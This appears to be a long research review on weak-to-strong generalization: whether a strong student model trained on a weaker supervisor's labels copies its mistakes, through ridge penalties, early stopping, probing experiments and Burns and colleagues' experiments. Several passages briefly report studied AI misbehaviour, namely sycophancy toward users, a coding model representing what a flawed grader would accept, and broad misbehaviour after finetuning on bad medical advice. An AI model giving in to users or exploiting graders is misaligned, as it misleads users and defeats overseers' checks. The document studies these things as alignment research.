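Let the truth u and a second quantity v be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the supervisor answer g = u + 0.5v. The supervisor's mean squared error is then 0.5² = 0.25. The student's representation has one entry proportional to u, with variance A, and one proportional to v, with variance B. A and B measure how salient the two features are.

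Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error against the labels plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. Because the two entries are uncorrelated, each weight has its own solution, and with plenty of labels the student outputs

s = [A/(A + λ)] u + 0.5 [B/(B + λ)] v

A feature keeps almost all of its coefficient if its variance is far above λ, and almost none if it is far below.

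| Variance of the truth feature | Variance of the error feature | Penalty λ | Student's output | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | u + 0.5v | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.91u + 0.05v | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8u + 0.4v | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.09u + 0.45v | 1.03 |

When the truth is the more salient feature, any penalty up to about 1 helps. When the variances are swapped, so that the truth is less salient, only penalties below about 0.00005 help, and they lower the error by less than 0.00001. A penalty of 0.1 then removes most of the truth and leaves the student four times worse than its supervisor.

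With equal variances, the student outputs 0.8g. Its squared error is lower than the supervisor's because smaller answers are closer to the truth on average, but each answer keeps the supervisor's sign. On a yes-or-no question, where only the sign matters, the student therefore repeats all of the supervisor's mistakes.

Salience helps the truth only while the penalty is large enough, as in the minimum-norm example once some labels were wrong. Suppose a developer minimises the total squared error plus a fixed penalty of 100 times the squared weights. Dividing by the number of labels gives λ = 0.1 with 1,000 labels but λ = 0.0001 with a million. With the smaller λ, the student's error rises from 0.01 to about 0.245.

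Developers usually choose a penalty by testing on held-out examples. If the supervisor also labelled those examples, a penalty of zero scores best, because it gives the closest copy of the supervisor. No other test on the same data can show which penalty best recovers the truth, since the truth could equally well be u + v, in which case the student with λ = 0.1 would have an error of 0.92. Choosing that penalty therefore assumes that the supervisor's mistakes involve the less salient feature.

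### A supervisor with too small a penalty

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression on the same features. The supervisor trains on n labels that are correct apart from random noise of variance σ², and the student trains on the supervisor's answers to new questions. All d features have equal variance, and the truth is equally likely to point in any direction. The supervisor's best ridge penalty is then σ²d/n.

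The student can beat the supervisor only if the supervisor used a smaller penalty than that, which the student can make up for with a penalty of its own. Any student penalty between zero and some upper limit works when there are more weak labels than features. If there are fewer labels than features, the student's penalty has to fall between a lower and an upper limit, and in some settings no penalty works.

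For example, with 500 features, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty for the supervisor is 0.25. A supervisor trained with no penalty has an error of about 0.33. Given unlimited weak labels, a student with a penalty of 1/3 reduces this to 0.25, and any positive penalty below 1 reduces it somewhat. But this student outputs three quarters of each of the supervisor's answers, so the signs don't change, as in the two-feature example with equal variances.

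To correct signs, the student has to treat some directions differently from others. Moniri and Hassani model this by assuming pretraining has made one direction much more salient than the rest. If ζ is the correlation between that direction and the truth, the student's error falls by an amount proportional to ζ². In their simulations, the student could beat even a supervisor with the best possible penalty when ζ was large, but not when it was small. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that a ridge student's advantage can be large enough to change the scaling law for its test error.

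Someone who trained the supervisor would know d, n and the penalty, and might be able to estimate σ². They could then work out whether the supervisor's penalty was too small without checking any of its answers. No comparable calculation is available for a human reviewer. In either case, the student becomes an exact copy of the supervisor as the student's labels become plentiful and its penalty goes to zero.

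### Early stopping

Early stopping has a similar effect to a penalty. Suppose the student's weights start at zero and gradient descent changes them in very small steps. With a suitable unit of time, the coefficient of a feature with variance A reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−At) of its final value by time t. In the two-feature example with variances 1 and 0.01, the student learns the truth a hundred times faster than the error.

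| Training time | Share of the truth learned | Share of the error learned | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.0006 |
| 50 | 100% | 39% | 0.04 |
| 200 | 100% | 86% | 0.19 |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 0.25 |

Any stopping time after about 0.7 gives a gain. If the variances are swapped, the student learns the error first and is worse than its supervisor at every stopping time.

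Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, prove that early stopping can produce a large gain in neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the output weights. The supervisor has few hidden units and fits the truth as well as its width allows. The student is so much wider that it could reproduce the supervisor.

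Suppose the truth is scaled to have an average square of 1. Ignoring constant factors, the student's error is then at most the supervisor's error to the power 1.49 for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, and to the power 2 for linear networks. If the supervisor's error is 0.01, the student's is at most about 0.001 with ReLU units and 0.0001 in a linear network. Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's, so it can't fall below 0.000075 when the supervisor's error is 0.01, or below about 0.19 when the supervisor's error is 0.5.

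### When to stop

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that ReLU networks can also reach the power of 2, and works out when the student has to stop training. The inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions. The paper breaks each function into spherical harmonics, which are patterns on the sphere that get finer as their degree rises. The student learns patterns of degree k after a time of order d^(k+1). A supervisor with d^α hidden units can learn patterns of degree below α, and its errors are concentrated at degrees near α.

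Suppose the truth is a pattern of degree two and the supervisor has d³ hidden units. The supervisor's error is then of order 1/d. The student learns the truth after a time of order d³, and if training stops soon afterwards, its error is of order 1/d². By a time of order d⁵, the student has also learned patterns of degree four, which contain much of the supervisor's error, and it has lost its advantage over the supervisor. If training never stops, the student reproduces the supervisor exactly. With d = 100, d³ and d⁵ differ by a factor of 10,000, so the developer wouldn't need to choose the stopping time precisely.

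Targets that mix several degrees are harder. Suppose the same supervisor is trained on a target with a small degree-four part, which makes up about 1/d of the target's total squared size. The supervisor can't represent that part, so its labels barely contain it. The supervisor's error is still of order 1/d, but the student can now reduce it by at most a constant factor, no matter when training stops. Oliveira and Paquette conclude that a student can suppress errors caused by the supervisor's particular random features but can't recover what the supervisor couldn't represent.

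A supervisor with d⁵ hidden units can learn both degrees, but there may still be no ideal time to stop training the student. If the true function's degree-four part is only of order d⁻⁵, the student starts copying the supervisor's degree-four errors while it is still learning that part. The supervisor's error is of order d⁻³ and the best student's is of order d⁻⁵, which is larger than the square of the supervisor's error, d⁻⁶.

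These results suggest a way to choose a stopping time without clean labels. If the supervisor can learn the whole target, the student gains as long as it stops after learning the target's highest degree and before reaching degree α. The value of α depends only on the supervisor's width, so a developer who knows the width could train the student up to the last degree below α. But the developer would also have to know that the supervisor can learn the whole target, which the weak labels don't show, and that the supervisor's errors come only from its limited width. A reviewer who approves broken code because it is tidy makes errors for a different reason, and the student may learn to recognise tidiness early.

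Oliveira and Paquette prove their theorems for formulas that should match the networks' errors as d grows. They assume this match for ReLU networks, though simulations with d up to 28 agree closely with the formulas. They also assume an infinitely wide student and unlimited weak labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) finds that early stopping also helps convolutional networks, whose features change during training. When data are abundant, there is a time when the student fits the correctly labelled examples, but a developer would still need to find out when that is.

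Early stopping may be unnecessary when the supervisor's mistakes are random. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with some of the labels randomised. Shallow networks and models with fixed features got worse late in training. Larger and deeper convolutional networks hardly needed early stopping, even though they eventually fitted all the random labels. A network can therefore memorise a mistake on one question without repeating it on others.

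### Fitting every label without copying the supervisor

This is known as benign overfitting. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) proves that it can also occur when the student can represent its supervisor exactly. The student has many more features than weak labels, so many heads fit the labels perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. A few features, called favoured, have much larger variance than the rest. The truth is the sign of one favoured feature, and the student favours that feature more strongly than the supervisor does.

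The supervisor learns from n correct labels, which is so few that its accuracy approaches 50% as n grows. Its head contains a little of the truth, along with errors spread thinly over a huge number of unfavoured features. The student's head is also a mixture. Let S be the size of the part of its output that follows the truth, and C the size of everything else. Then

accuracy = ½ + arctan(S/C)/π

The student is right 75% of the time if S equals C, and 97% of the time if S is ten times C. Above a threshold number of weak labels, S/C grows without limit as n grows, and the student's accuracy approaches 100%. Below the threshold, S/C shrinks to zero and the student ends up guessing like its supervisor.

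For instance, suppose both models use the same n³ features and n^0.25 of them are favoured. The variance of the unfavoured features is about 1, while that of the favoured ones is n^0.9 in the supervisor and n^1.4 in the student. The theorem then gives a threshold of n^1.35 weak labels and guarantees success from there up to n^1.6. For n = 1,000, that range is about 11,000 to 63,000 labels, and the models have a billion features. These figures only indicate the scale, because the theorem describes the limit of large n. In simulations with n = 50, accuracy rose gradually instead of jumping.

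Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to lose its advantage and imitate its supervisor once it has many more weak labels than features, because the labels then determine its weights. They also expect imitation with fewer labels if the supervisor's errors lie mostly in one direction that the student moderately favours, though they don't prove this. The code reviewer's errors are of this kind because a single feature detects all of them. Benign overfitting is more plausible for errors that have no common cause.

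Xue and colleagues prove a more general result, of which their worked example with the many small features is one case.

To use Wu and Sahai's thresholds, a developer would need to know how strongly each model favours the truth. The developer can measure the student's variances on unlabelled questions, but can't tell from them whether the truth is among the favoured features.

### How many weak labels are too many?

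Zeinalpour and Najafi study a student that uses the same features as its supervisor and trains without a penalty until it fits every label. If there are p features and at least p weak labels, the labels determine all the weights, and the student copies the supervisor exactly. With m < p labels, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in an m-dimensional subspace.

On average, the student keeps some fraction of the supervisor's weight in each direction, and these fractions add up to m. Directions with larger variance keep larger fractions. If all directions have the same variance, each keeps the fraction m/p, truth and error shrink equally, and there is no gain. If the variances differ, this shrinkage can remove more error than truth.

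In one set of simulations, the models had 400 features, and the supervisor had trained on 200 noisy labels. The variance of the i-th feature was i^(−1.8), and the noise variance was 0.5. The student began to beat its supervisor at about 17 weak labels, and its advantage shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400. With feature variances of i^(−2.2) and a noise variance of 2, the student beat its supervisor with one or two weak labels, did worse with 3 to 29, and beat it again with 30 or more.

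Zeinalpour and Najafi also consider students with more random features than their supervisors. Suppose there are 400 input dimensions, the truth depends on 20 of them, the supervisor has 16 random features and the student has 320. Their formulas predict a gain with about 45 to 143 weak labels, and again with more than about 650. The second range has no upper limit because 320 features can't reproduce every function of 400 inputs, so part of the supervisor's error stays outside the span of the student's features. A student with more than 400 features copies the supervisor perfectly once it has more than 400 labels.

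In the version with shared features, a developer can make some choices without clean labels. If the variances follow a power law i^(−α), with α greater than 1 and at most 2, then as p grows, setting the number of weak labels to any fixed fraction of p gives a gain, however noisy the supervisor's training labels were. The developer can estimate α from unlabelled questions. For steeper power laws, the minimum number of weak labels also depends on how the supervisor was trained. These results assume that the supervisor's errors come from noise and too little data, and that the truth is equally likely to give weight to any feature. If someone deliberately taught the supervisor a wrong rule about a high-variance feature, the student would probably keep that rule.

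### Starting near the truth

The students above mostly start with weights of zero, but a pretrained model may start much closer to the truth. If the head in the two-feature example already outputs u, training it on the weak labels can only raise its error, from 0 towards 0.25. Weak labels are useful only if they provide information that the student lacks or doesn't already use.

Moniri and Hassani give the example of holding a conversation in a language the student doesn't know. The student learned to reason in pretraining, while the supervisor can't reason but knows the vocabulary and grammar. In their mathematical version, each skill is a direction in the input, with reasoning as the hard direction and vocabulary and grammar as the easy one. After one large step of gradient descent on the supervisor's labels, the student has learned the easy direction and kept the hard one. They warn that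 training for too long could make the student forget the hard direction.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe what happens over a longer training run. Let r be the distance between the student's weights and the true ones. If the student starts close enough, the pull of the weak labels towards the truth is at least

μr² − φr

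where μ depends on the task and φ is a limit on the supervisor's systematic bias. This is positive only when r is greater than φ/μ. The student can therefore improve until it is about that far from the truth, after which nothing guarantees further progress. More labels reduce random noise but leave φ unchanged. The guarantee requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the network's activation function, although students in simulations succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

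A short training run can also be seen as a compromise between the pretrained model and the weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses this compromise and finds that, if the model and the labels are both biased, the result generally doesn't converge to the truth as data accumulate. Some mixture of the two could cancel their biases, but finding it requires information about the truth.

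### The limits of close agreement

Whatever keeps a student from copying its supervisor, any advantage this gives the student disappears as their answers converge. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for classifiers that output probabilities. If each model's error is measured as its KL divergence from the truth, the two errors differ by at most C√D, where C is a constant and D is the average KL divergence between the supervisor's answers and the student's. A student that fits the weak labels very closely on new questions can therefore be only slightly better or worse than its supervisor.

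The paper proves a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. On a scale from 0 to 2, the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most

2√(1 − e^(−D))

This is about 0.20 when D is 0.01 and 0.02 when D is 0.0001. A student can therefore learn its supervisor's overconfidence as well as its mistakes.

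The paper warns against excessive training on these grounds, and in its experiments extra passes through the weak labels lowered one language model's accuracy (GPT-2-XL) below its supervisor's. But the bounds can't be used to decide when to stop, because a large D, like a large misfit, can accompany either a gain or a loss.

A few clean labels can help, because a developer can use them to compare versions of the student saved at several points during training. Li and Cai's bound on mixing finished students covers both ridge regression and early-stopped least squares, so with ten saved versions, at most nine directions remain unresolved. But if the error is more salient than the truth, as in the last row of the ridge example, every saved version may be worse than the supervisor.

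## Do language models encode what someone else would answer separately from the truth?

The two-number student could copy its reviewer because the example gave it a number for tidy but broken code. In a real language model, pretraining determines the directions. The zero-gain result applies to such a model only if a linear head can predict the supervisor's errors from the model's representation.

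### Reasons to expect a simulating direction

Language models learn by predicting text that people wrote, and much of that text is wrong. If the writer of a post thinks the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, a model predicts the next sentence better by following that misconception than by following the facts. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for representing common mistakes as well as the truth, and for keeping the two separate, since an encyclopedia and a conspiracy forum may continue the same sentence differently.

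The supervisor's answers may be in the training data too. Programmers publish their code reviews, and text from small models ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train larger ones. If the training data includes thousands of the supervisor's answers, the student has already been trained to predict them.

Neither reason guarantees that a model has a direction for one particular supervisor's answers. Pretraining data contains the mistakes of millions of writers, and one supervisor's mistakes may be unusual. If they are, a direction for common mistakes would match them only partly, and a partial match does limited damage. In the earlier example of a supervisor that is right 90% of the time, a feature with a correlation of 0.5 lowered the gain from 0.36 to 0.27.

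### Why more hypotheses may not be enough

A student may be unable to copy its supervisor even if it can consider every hypothesis that the supervisor can. Suppose the supervisor thinks that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. If it labels each flip separately by sampling from its own predictions, the labels will look something like heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. Neither of the supervisor's hypotheses could produce this sequence, so the student also needs the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

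The example depends on sampling the flips separately. A supervisor that stuck to one hypothesis would label every flip the same way, and the student could match that. Still, to copy a supervisor exactly, the student generally has to represent how the supervisor combines its hypotheses, which can take much more capacity than the supervisor has. Similarly, emulating an old games console faithfully takes a far more powerful computer than the console. So a slightly stronger student might be unable to copy a supervisor that a much stronger student could copy exactly.

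Linear heads with numerical outputs can handle mixtures more easily, because a span contains every weighted average of its members. If one head outputs +1 for every flip and another outputs −1, a third outputs 0, which is the supervisor's average prediction. The individual labels vary randomly around 0, but with enough labels the variation averages out. A head that passes its sum through a sigmoid can't always reproduce a mixture of two other heads' probabilities, so the argument still partly applies to such heads. The argument matters most when the supervisor relies on something missing entirely from the student's representation, such as car designs when the student sees only logos.

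### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues finetuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make plausible but systematic errors when it contained Bob. They took eight pretrained models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and finetuned each one separately on 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which made 96 models. Under the rules used to label Bob's training examples, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 41 + 36 = 87 and rejects 77. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

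Before running the experiments, the researchers considered several ways a model might answer in character. It might represent only the answer of the character in the prompt, in which case no probe can find the truth in Bob's prompts. It might always represent both characters' answers. Or it might always represent the truth, or a typical writer's view, and adjust only its output to suit the character.

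Linear probes were trained on prompts with Alice and tested on prompts with Bob to find out whether they detect the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. The probes are scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5. On questions where the characters disagree, a score of 1 means that the probe's ranking fully matches Alice's answers, and 0 means that it fully matches Bob's. Probes on the middle layers still predicted Alice's correct answers when the model was about to answer as Bob.

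The researchers also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts. These probes didn't follow the model's output either. The characters give opposite answers on these questions, so this suggests that Bob's answer stays at least partly readable while the model is answering correctly. This result is the closest the experiment comes to showing a truth direction and a simulating direction side by side.

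The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful contexts. It recovered 75% when the probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In that harder test, the method reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

The floor is close to the zero-gain example. It comes from a last-layer probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, which scored 0.53 against the truth, little better than guessing. A probe trained on correct labels scored about 0.86 on the same layer and prompts. So a linear head could have read most of the truth from these activations, but training on Bob's labels produced one that didn't.

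However, the researchers created Bob's errors by finetuning the models to work out his answers and give them when his name appeared. The experiment shows that one network can hold both sets of answers in linear form, but not that ordinary pretraining produces a direction for a real supervisor's mistakes. Even with direct training, the models had difficulty learning Bob's rule for capital cities, which is to say yes to any city that is the largest in its region. The floor (0.89) ended up close to the ceiling (0.93).

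The choice of layer also matters. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's prompts sometimes switched to predicting the model's output, though probes trained without labels rarely did. Weak-to-strong learning often uses a head on the last layer, where the truth was still decodable but probes trained only on truthful examples were less likely to recover it.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with Mamba, a recurrent network, and with a transformer of similar size. In both networks, probes trained on Alice's prompts still predicted her answers in Bob's prompts, so the result isn't limited to transformers.

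### Characters with false beliefs

Researchers can test this with stories, without training errors into the model. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses stories about characters who may or may not notice a change. In one, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. "The milk pitcher contains oat milk" is then false, but Noor still believes it if she didn't see the swap. Each statement has one label for whether it is true and another for whether the character believes it.

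The researchers trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, the components that move information between words. Many heads encoded whether the statement was true. Probes for what the character believed did no better than chance on most heads, but reached more than 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers. Some heads encoded both truth and belief well enough for a single linear classifier to distinguish all four combinations.

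Next, they pushed the activations along some of these directions while the model answered questions. Random directions and the direction for the character's belief alone had almost no effect. A direction that combined "the character believes this" with "this is false" raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. In DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems to have shifted DeepSeek-7B towards one kind of answer without making it much better at distinguishing the two situations.

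Language models may also represent a character's beliefs less stably than the truth. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up results in which the representation of the true situation was fairly stable, but that of a character's belief changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. A linear head would have trouble copying a supervisor from such a representation, because its fixed weights work only if the supervisor's belief is encoded the same way across questions.

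In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) traced how models separate a character's belief from reality in short passages such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found one component that holds the colour and another, at the end of the question, that selects whose colour to report. Changing the first component altered answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief. Removing the second lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, whereas removing a random component of the same size made almost no difference. In a related task that required inferring a belief from what a character saw, three models with about 7 billion parameters succeeded, but three with about 3 billion were unreliable.

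On this account, the model looks up Anna's belief when the question asks for it, instead of storing it separately. If the same is true of supervisors, a model asked only whether a program works may not work out what the reviewer would say. Its representation could then lack the reviewer's verdict, even if the model would predict that verdict well when asked. But a head could still learn to imitate the reviewer's verdicts from features such as the program's tidiness.

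Predicting a character's answer in the stories is also much easier than predicting a real supervisor's. The text includes what the character believes or saw, whereas the student in the code example has to recognise which broken programs would fool the reviewer.

### Historical beliefs, users and graders

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied mistakes that people really made. They wrote some statements, all false today, that a historical figure would have believed and some that the same person would have rejected. For Darwin, the first kind includes the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. In Llama 3.3 70B, the direction that separates the two kinds is almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003.

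Two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular, so the small cosine is mainly evidence that the probe for historical beliefs isn't a second truth probe. A linear head can still combine the two. The simulating head in the code example similarly added a detector for the reviewer's mistakes to the truth direction. If the historical direction detects false statements that Darwin believed, adding enough of it to the truth direction would reproduce Darwin's judgments of false statements. To reproduce his judgments of true statements as well, a head would need another feature for modern truths that he would have rejected.

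Getting the model to play a character barely changed its representation of truth. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, finetuning on 300 in-character answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05, although the model readily spoke as the character. Finetuning on bad medical advice, which makes models behave badly in many unrelated ways, had a larger effect. It raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities and the people behind them by 0.28. It also rotated the truth direction, leaving a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions. An analysis that treats the representation as fixed does not account for such changes.

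Evidence about users is less direct. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained probes to detect when a model gives in to a user who repeats a false claim or presses an opinion. The probes worked well on the kind of disagreement they were trained on. Those trained on false claims also worked on opinions in Gemma 3 12B (an AUROC of 0.91), but much less well in Llama 3.1 8B (0.61). The probes used activations recorded after the model had replied, so they could detect that it had given in even if those activations didn't encode what the user believed. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that activations during a model's reasoning show how strongly it is leaning towards the user's suggestion at each step. This also measures the model's own tendency, which can differ from the user's belief whenever the model disagrees.

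In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) found separate linear signals for a coding model's assessment of correctness and its understanding of what a flawed grader would accept. Probes for these signals had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.90, but their labels came from the model's stated assessments, not the grader's verdicts.

### What a successful probe leaves open

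A probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting something that only correlates with truth. Many truth probes use datasets of simple statements about cities, animals and chemical elements, which an informed person would judge correctly. On these statements, a direction for what an informed person would say fits the labels as well as a direction for the truth. If a supervisor answers 95% of a set of test questions correctly, a probe that perfectly predicts the supervisor's answers would also be 95% accurate against the truth. It could easily be mistaken for a truth probe, even though it would be wrong on every question the supervisor gets wrong.

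Testing a probe on new kinds of sentences rules out some other explanations for its accuracy. A probe might only detect whether two terms often occur together, for example. Such a probe would fail on negated sentences, because "Paris" and "France" occur together in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned 70B model. In a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights, probes for statements about animals scored only 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the pretrained model, so the probes weren't creating the truth direction themselves.

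But negation can't distinguish the truth from human opinion. Someone who knows that Paris is in France also knows that "Paris is not in France" is false, and someone who is mistaken about a fact will usually be mistaken about its negation too. Bao and colleagues' probes also kept working when statements were turned into questions, but that test has the same limitation. As with clean labels, only questions that the supervisor gets wrong can separate the two directions, which is why the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree were useful.

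A language model may not have one stable belief for a probe to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A probe that tracks the truth in one kind of prompt could therefore track a character's view in another.

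Two experiments illustrate that a model may not use information that a probe can detect. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Steele and colleagues could tell from the activations at a colour word whether it came from the clause about belief or the one about reality, with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28. Yet the component at that word that controlled the answer didn't distinguish between the two clauses, and the model made its choice later, at the end of the question. Mallen and colleagues tested several of their probes by reversing the model's activations along each probe's direction. Reversing them along the difference between the average true and average false activations changed the model's answers far more than reversing them along the direction found by logistic regression, even though both kinds of probe could recover the truth from Bob's prompts.

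A new head can read a direction either way, so for weak-to-strong learning it matters more how closely the directions in a representation can reproduce the supervisor's errors. A probe's accuracy measures this only roughly. When yes and no are equally common and equally easy to predict, a prediction that is right 80% of the time has a 0.6 correlation with the correct label. Suppose a student's only extra feature had that correlation with the part of a 90%-accurate supervisor's answers that the truth doesn't explain. With answers coded as ±1, the student's mean squared error would be about 0.17, compared with 0.40 for the supervisor and 0.04 for a student that couldn't represent the supervisor's mistakes at all.

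## Do strong students copy their supervisors' errors in experiments?

Probes show only what a head could learn from a representation, so to find out what a student learns from weak labels, researchers have to train one and compare its mistakes with its supervisor's. Burns and colleagues provided the first systematic evidence in December 2023, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute differed by up to a factor of ten million. Almost every student beat its supervisor, but students of every size repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

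### How much of the gap students recovered

The researchers tested students on 22 language datasets converted to yes-or-no questions, a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies people preferred. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling even when the supervisor was very weak, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On the chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when student and supervisor were closer in size. In reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

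Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to how developers steer chatbots, and Burns and colleagues left open why its results were so much worse. Newer small models give similar results, with a PGR of around 0.2 for most of the earlier methods that Wen and colleagues tuned by hand.

### Overfitting within one epoch

In reward modelling, a student much larger than its supervisor often improved at first, then got worse well before finishing one pass through the training data. The student had seen each label at most once by then, so memorising individual labels can't explain the decline. It must have learned patterns in the supervisor's mistakes that carried over to new questions. When the two models were closer in size, the student's accuracy typically kept rising.

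Burns and colleagues measured the harm from training too long by stopping when the student did best against the correct test answers. This raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this cheating because a developer with only weak labels couldn't do it. Using the weak labels to choose when to stop recovered only about a third of the 15 points. The rise and fall in accuracy resembles what the theory of early stopping describes, where a student learns the truth, which is more salient, before it learns the supervisor's errors.

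*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model generates several answers to a problem and training rewards those that match the label. With half of the labels wrong, Qwen3-4B-Base at first improved about as fast on the mislabelled problems as on the others, but later fell behind on them. The paper also notes that if a model never generates the wrong answer given by a label, that label wastes training effort but does not actively mislead the model, because all its attempts get the same reward.

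### Which mistakes students repeated

Burns and colleagues measured how often each student gave the same answer as its supervisor. On yes-or-no questions, a student that got everything right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which indicates copying.

For example, suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its student repeats 66 of those correct answers, copies 18 of the 30 mistakes, and corrects the other 12. The student is right about 66 + 12 = 78 questions and agrees with the supervisor on 66 + 18 = 84. Agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy whenever the student copies more mistakes than it adds. Here it copies 18 and adds 4 on questions the supervisor answered correctly.

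Larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did, especially on questions the supervisor got wrong, so they copied fewer mistakes. This surprised the researchers because training rewarded imitation, larger students had more capacity to imitate, and training was not stopped early. The trend also appeared in the cross-entropy between the student's answers and the supervisor's. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) also reports that larger students agree less with the supervisor.

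Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. But on a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong, a student that disagrees with the supervisor is right. Larger students may therefore have copied fewer errors either because they couldn't easily represent them or because the truth was more salient to them and they learned it first. With many more labels, a student that can't represent the errors would still not copy them, but one that merely learns the truth first would go on to learn the errors too.

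Burns and colleagues trained linear heads on fixed representations for up to 200 epochs without a penalty on the weights, and kept the version that agreed best with the weak labels on held-out questions. The gains were similar to those from finetuning. A short training run is therefore not the only thing that kept students from copying their supervisors' errors, though a shortage of labels could have contributed.

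Making imitation harder didn't help. When Burns and colleagues added random noise to the weak labels, students simulated their supervisors less well, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. Stronger penalties on the weights didn't help significantly either. The researchers note that such penalties could matter more for students that fit the weak labels well, which theirs did not.

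EleutherAI's *weak to strong* repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. Linear heads trained on the same weak labels did worse than finetuned students on many datasets, and sometimes had extremely low PGRs. EleutherAI attached these heads to a middle layer, so the heads could have failed because that layer represented the truth poorly rather than because they copied the supervisor.

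### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested whether it matters which questions the supervisor gets wrong. For each dataset, they started with the correct labels and flipped as many of them as a real weak model would get wrong. In separate versions, they flipped labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on the questions where the ceiling model was least confident, and on those where it was most confidently right.

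The resulting students differed widely in accuracy, even though every set of labels for a dataset contained the same number of mistakes. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved at first, then began to learn its errors. When the mistakes were on the longest questions, this overfitting happened much faster, presumably because a language model can easily detect length. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

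Another experiment in the appendix closely matches the zero-gain construction. The researchers took one model's representation of SciQ, a dataset of science questions, and trained linear heads on only its first k entries as supervisors. The student was a head on more of the entries, so it could reproduce any such supervisor by giving the extra entries zero weight. As expected from the construction, the student did not substantially outperform its supervisor.

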